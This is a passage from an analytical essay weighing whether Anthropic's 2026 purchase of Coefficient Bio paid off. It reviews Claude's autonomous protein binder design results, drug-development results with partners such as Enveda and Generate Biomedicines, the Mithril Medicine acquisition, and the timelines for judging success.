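The August 2026 paper *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) comes much closer to what Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton did at Genentech. Two Claude models were given a prompt of about 16,000 words and designed small proteins to bind 16 targets. People chose the targets and paid for the computing, but made none of the design decisions. Two outside laboratories then made and tested the proteins.

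One target clumped together and gave no usable measurements. Against the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27%, and Claude found at least one binder for all but one target. The typical rate for such projects is 10 to 15%, according to Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). On a protein called RBX1, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in an open competition. Anthropic points out that small proteins like the ones Claude designed aren't a standard type of drug, and that a strong binder is only the first step toward a drug.

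The result could count for or against the purchase. Claude used only open-source design tools, which any laboratory can get, so specialists who build such tools may have become less valuable to Anthropic than they seemed in April. On the other hand, someone had to write the prompt, and about a third of it was scientific guidance that an expert designer would know, including how to choose a site on the target and which designs to discard. Frey and Stanton would have been well qualified to write it, but the paper's only human author is Amir Shanehsazzadeh. He wasn't a Coefficient founder and his only listed affiliation is Anthropic, so this work can't be credited to the purchase either.

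### The October results

Anthropic published its most commercial results on 27 October, the day after it filed publicly for its IPO. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes several months of work with six organizations. The table gives the main figures as reported by 龙玥 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, a Chinese account of the results.

| Partner | Work done with Claude | Reported result |
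|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning part of a cell therapy for solid tumors | A genetic component about 70% shorter; immune cells made about 10 times as many receptors |
| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies against food allergies | About 35,000 designs in a month; 3 beat the standard drug at removing an allergy antibody from immune cells |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving candidate drugs | About 1,010 variants tested in 10 weeks; binding more than 10 times stronger in the best one |
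| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents and drafting regulatory ones | Review time cut from over 25 hours to under 3 |
| The Column Group | Judging which drug targets to pursue | 45 pairs of targets and diseases assessed |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Planning early clinical trials | A first analysis from one prompt, in place of days of work |

*Anthropic's Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Enveda saved 89% of reviewers' time by using Claude. In the test behind that figure, Claude read 1,061 pages and found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, along with 7 they had missed. The result is promising, but 11 problems is a small sample. A system that catches only 76% of problems would still find all 11 about one time in twenty.

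The other results have similar limits. They come from Anthropic and partners who chose to work with it, and they mostly show faster work or better laboratory measurements. None is a drug that has helped a patient, and the published figures don't include any sales.

The list matches Coefficient's business surprisingly well. Bristol Myers Squibb, Enveda and The Column Group used Claude for roughly the planning, regulatory and drug-discovery tasks that The Information had listed for Coefficient's platform. BigHat and Divergence did the kind of antibody work that Frey and Stanton knew from Genentech.

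But six months before the deal, in *Claude for Life Sciences*, Anthropic had already set out to support the whole process from early discovery to commercialization. Claude also improved a great deal during 2026, and the partners' own scientists did much of the work. Six of them ran the project at Generate, and Enveda built its own system for feeding documents to Claude. Some of Coefficient's team probably worked on the October results, but no account of those results describes what the team contributed, so they can't be credited to the purchase.

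### Mithril Medicine

On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that it had bought another biotech company, Mithril Medicine, in July. Mithril had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (字母榜, 2026) reports that the company also had money from the venture firm Atlas Venture, part-time scientific advisers and 11 outside laboratories that did the experiments. Tranbarger used Claude to coordinate them, organize their data, track contracts and draft emails. Anthropic didn't publish the price.

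Mithril was developing treatments for two rare inherited muscle diseases, LAMA2-related muscular dystrophy and alpha-dystroglycanopathy. Both diseases break the connection between muscle cells and the tissue around them. Mithril's drug is an antibody meant to reconnect them, with one end that binds to the cell and another that binds to the surrounding tissue.

The company went from an idea to a first test in mice in under 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated ones. Four of the eight untreated mice died, compared with one on the highest dose. If the highest-dose group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in the drug's favor about one time in seven. The strength measurements are therefore better evidence than the deaths.

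These two programs became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects. Anthropic got them by buying Mithril, and Tranbarger had started them before joining Anthropic, so the mouse results can't be credited to the Coefficient purchase. Coefficient's people may have helped assess Mithril before Anthropic bought it, or may be working on its drugs now, but no one has publicly reported either.

Mithril also makes Coefficient's price look a little harder to defend. Both startups aimed to use AI to run a biotech company with very few people. Mithril had shown this could be done, at least as far as mice, while Coefficient had shown nothing in public. Without knowing Mithril's price, though, outsiders can't tell which was the better buy.

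### Where the founders are now

Frey is the only founder whose later role is public. IntuitionLabs' *Anthropic Acquires Coefficient Bio* (2026), which the consultancy updated on 28 October, says that Frey leads drug discovery and development research at Anthropic, with a team that is trying to make Claude the best model for biotech. The article also repeats the mistaken claim that Frey worked at Biogen, so it isn't a very careful source, but it seems to take the new role from Frey's own description.

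If Frey's reported role is correct, it is the best public evidence that the purchase has been useful. Anthropic had gone from selling a general model to drugmakers to running its own drug programs, and it put one of Coefficient's founders in charge of research in that area. Frey very likely had some part in the October work, but his job title doesn't show how much of it would have happened without the purchase.

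IntuitionLabs reports that Anthropic confirmed in an SEC filing that it completed the purchase in April. Anthropic describes Coefficient there as a developer of AI models for biological research. This is closer to Newcomer's account than to The Information's, which describes a planning platform. Frey gives a different account, in which Coefficient aimed to make founding and running biotech companies a process that can be improved step by step.

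It is unclear whether Aris Theologis, Joyce Hong and Samuel Stanton are still at Anthropic. Stanton was on the technical staff in April. There is no known report of a founder leaving, but people can leave a company of Anthropic's size without making the news, especially when the purchase was never announced.

### When would success show?

The first result to be known will be whether the staff stay. Their first year ends in April 2027, about two months after they can probably begin selling their deal shares. Departures that spring would be more worrying than departures in 2026, because they would suggest that the staff had stayed mainly for the shares.

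The next step would be a product. According to IntuitionLabs, analysts expect Anthropic to turn Coefficient's planning work into tools for Claude within 12 to 18 months of the deal, which means by October 2027 at the latest. A tool that drugmakers pay for, and that Anthropic says Coefficient's team built, would be much better evidence than anything published so far. To justify the original price, the team would need to bring in between $15 million and $370 million of extra sales a year, depending on how one values those sales. Outsiders could check this only if Anthropic published its life science sales, and even then they would have to guess the team's share.

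Anthropic wants to make research and development in the life sciences ten times faster, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (2026). Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis, is more cautious. He thinks AI could cut the time to develop a drug from twelve years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*.

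A tenfold speedup would cut twelve years to about 14 months. Mithril needed up to 18 months just to get from an idea to its first mouse results, and Anthropic doesn't expect to be ready for human trials before late 2028. Narasimhan's figures look much more realistic, because trials have to follow patients for months or years however quickly a computer designs the drug.

Success rates will take even longer to judge. Ten drug programs would produce an average of 0.8 approved drugs at an 8% success rate and 1.6 at 16%, so a company with ten programs could easily get one approval in either case. It would need roughly 110 programs to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence. Anthropic has announced two of its own, so any evidence of a higher success rate would have to come from its customers.

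*Anthropic's new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) reports that Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew in November 2025 that the first AI-designed drugs were only entering early trials and that it was "too early to call it." It is also too early to judge anything Coefficient's team has started. A drug program begun in April 2026 would reach patients in 2033 or 2034 at Narasimhan's faster pace, and in 2038 at the usual one. Under an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, the founders could leave with all their shares by 2030, years before the first drug could be approved.
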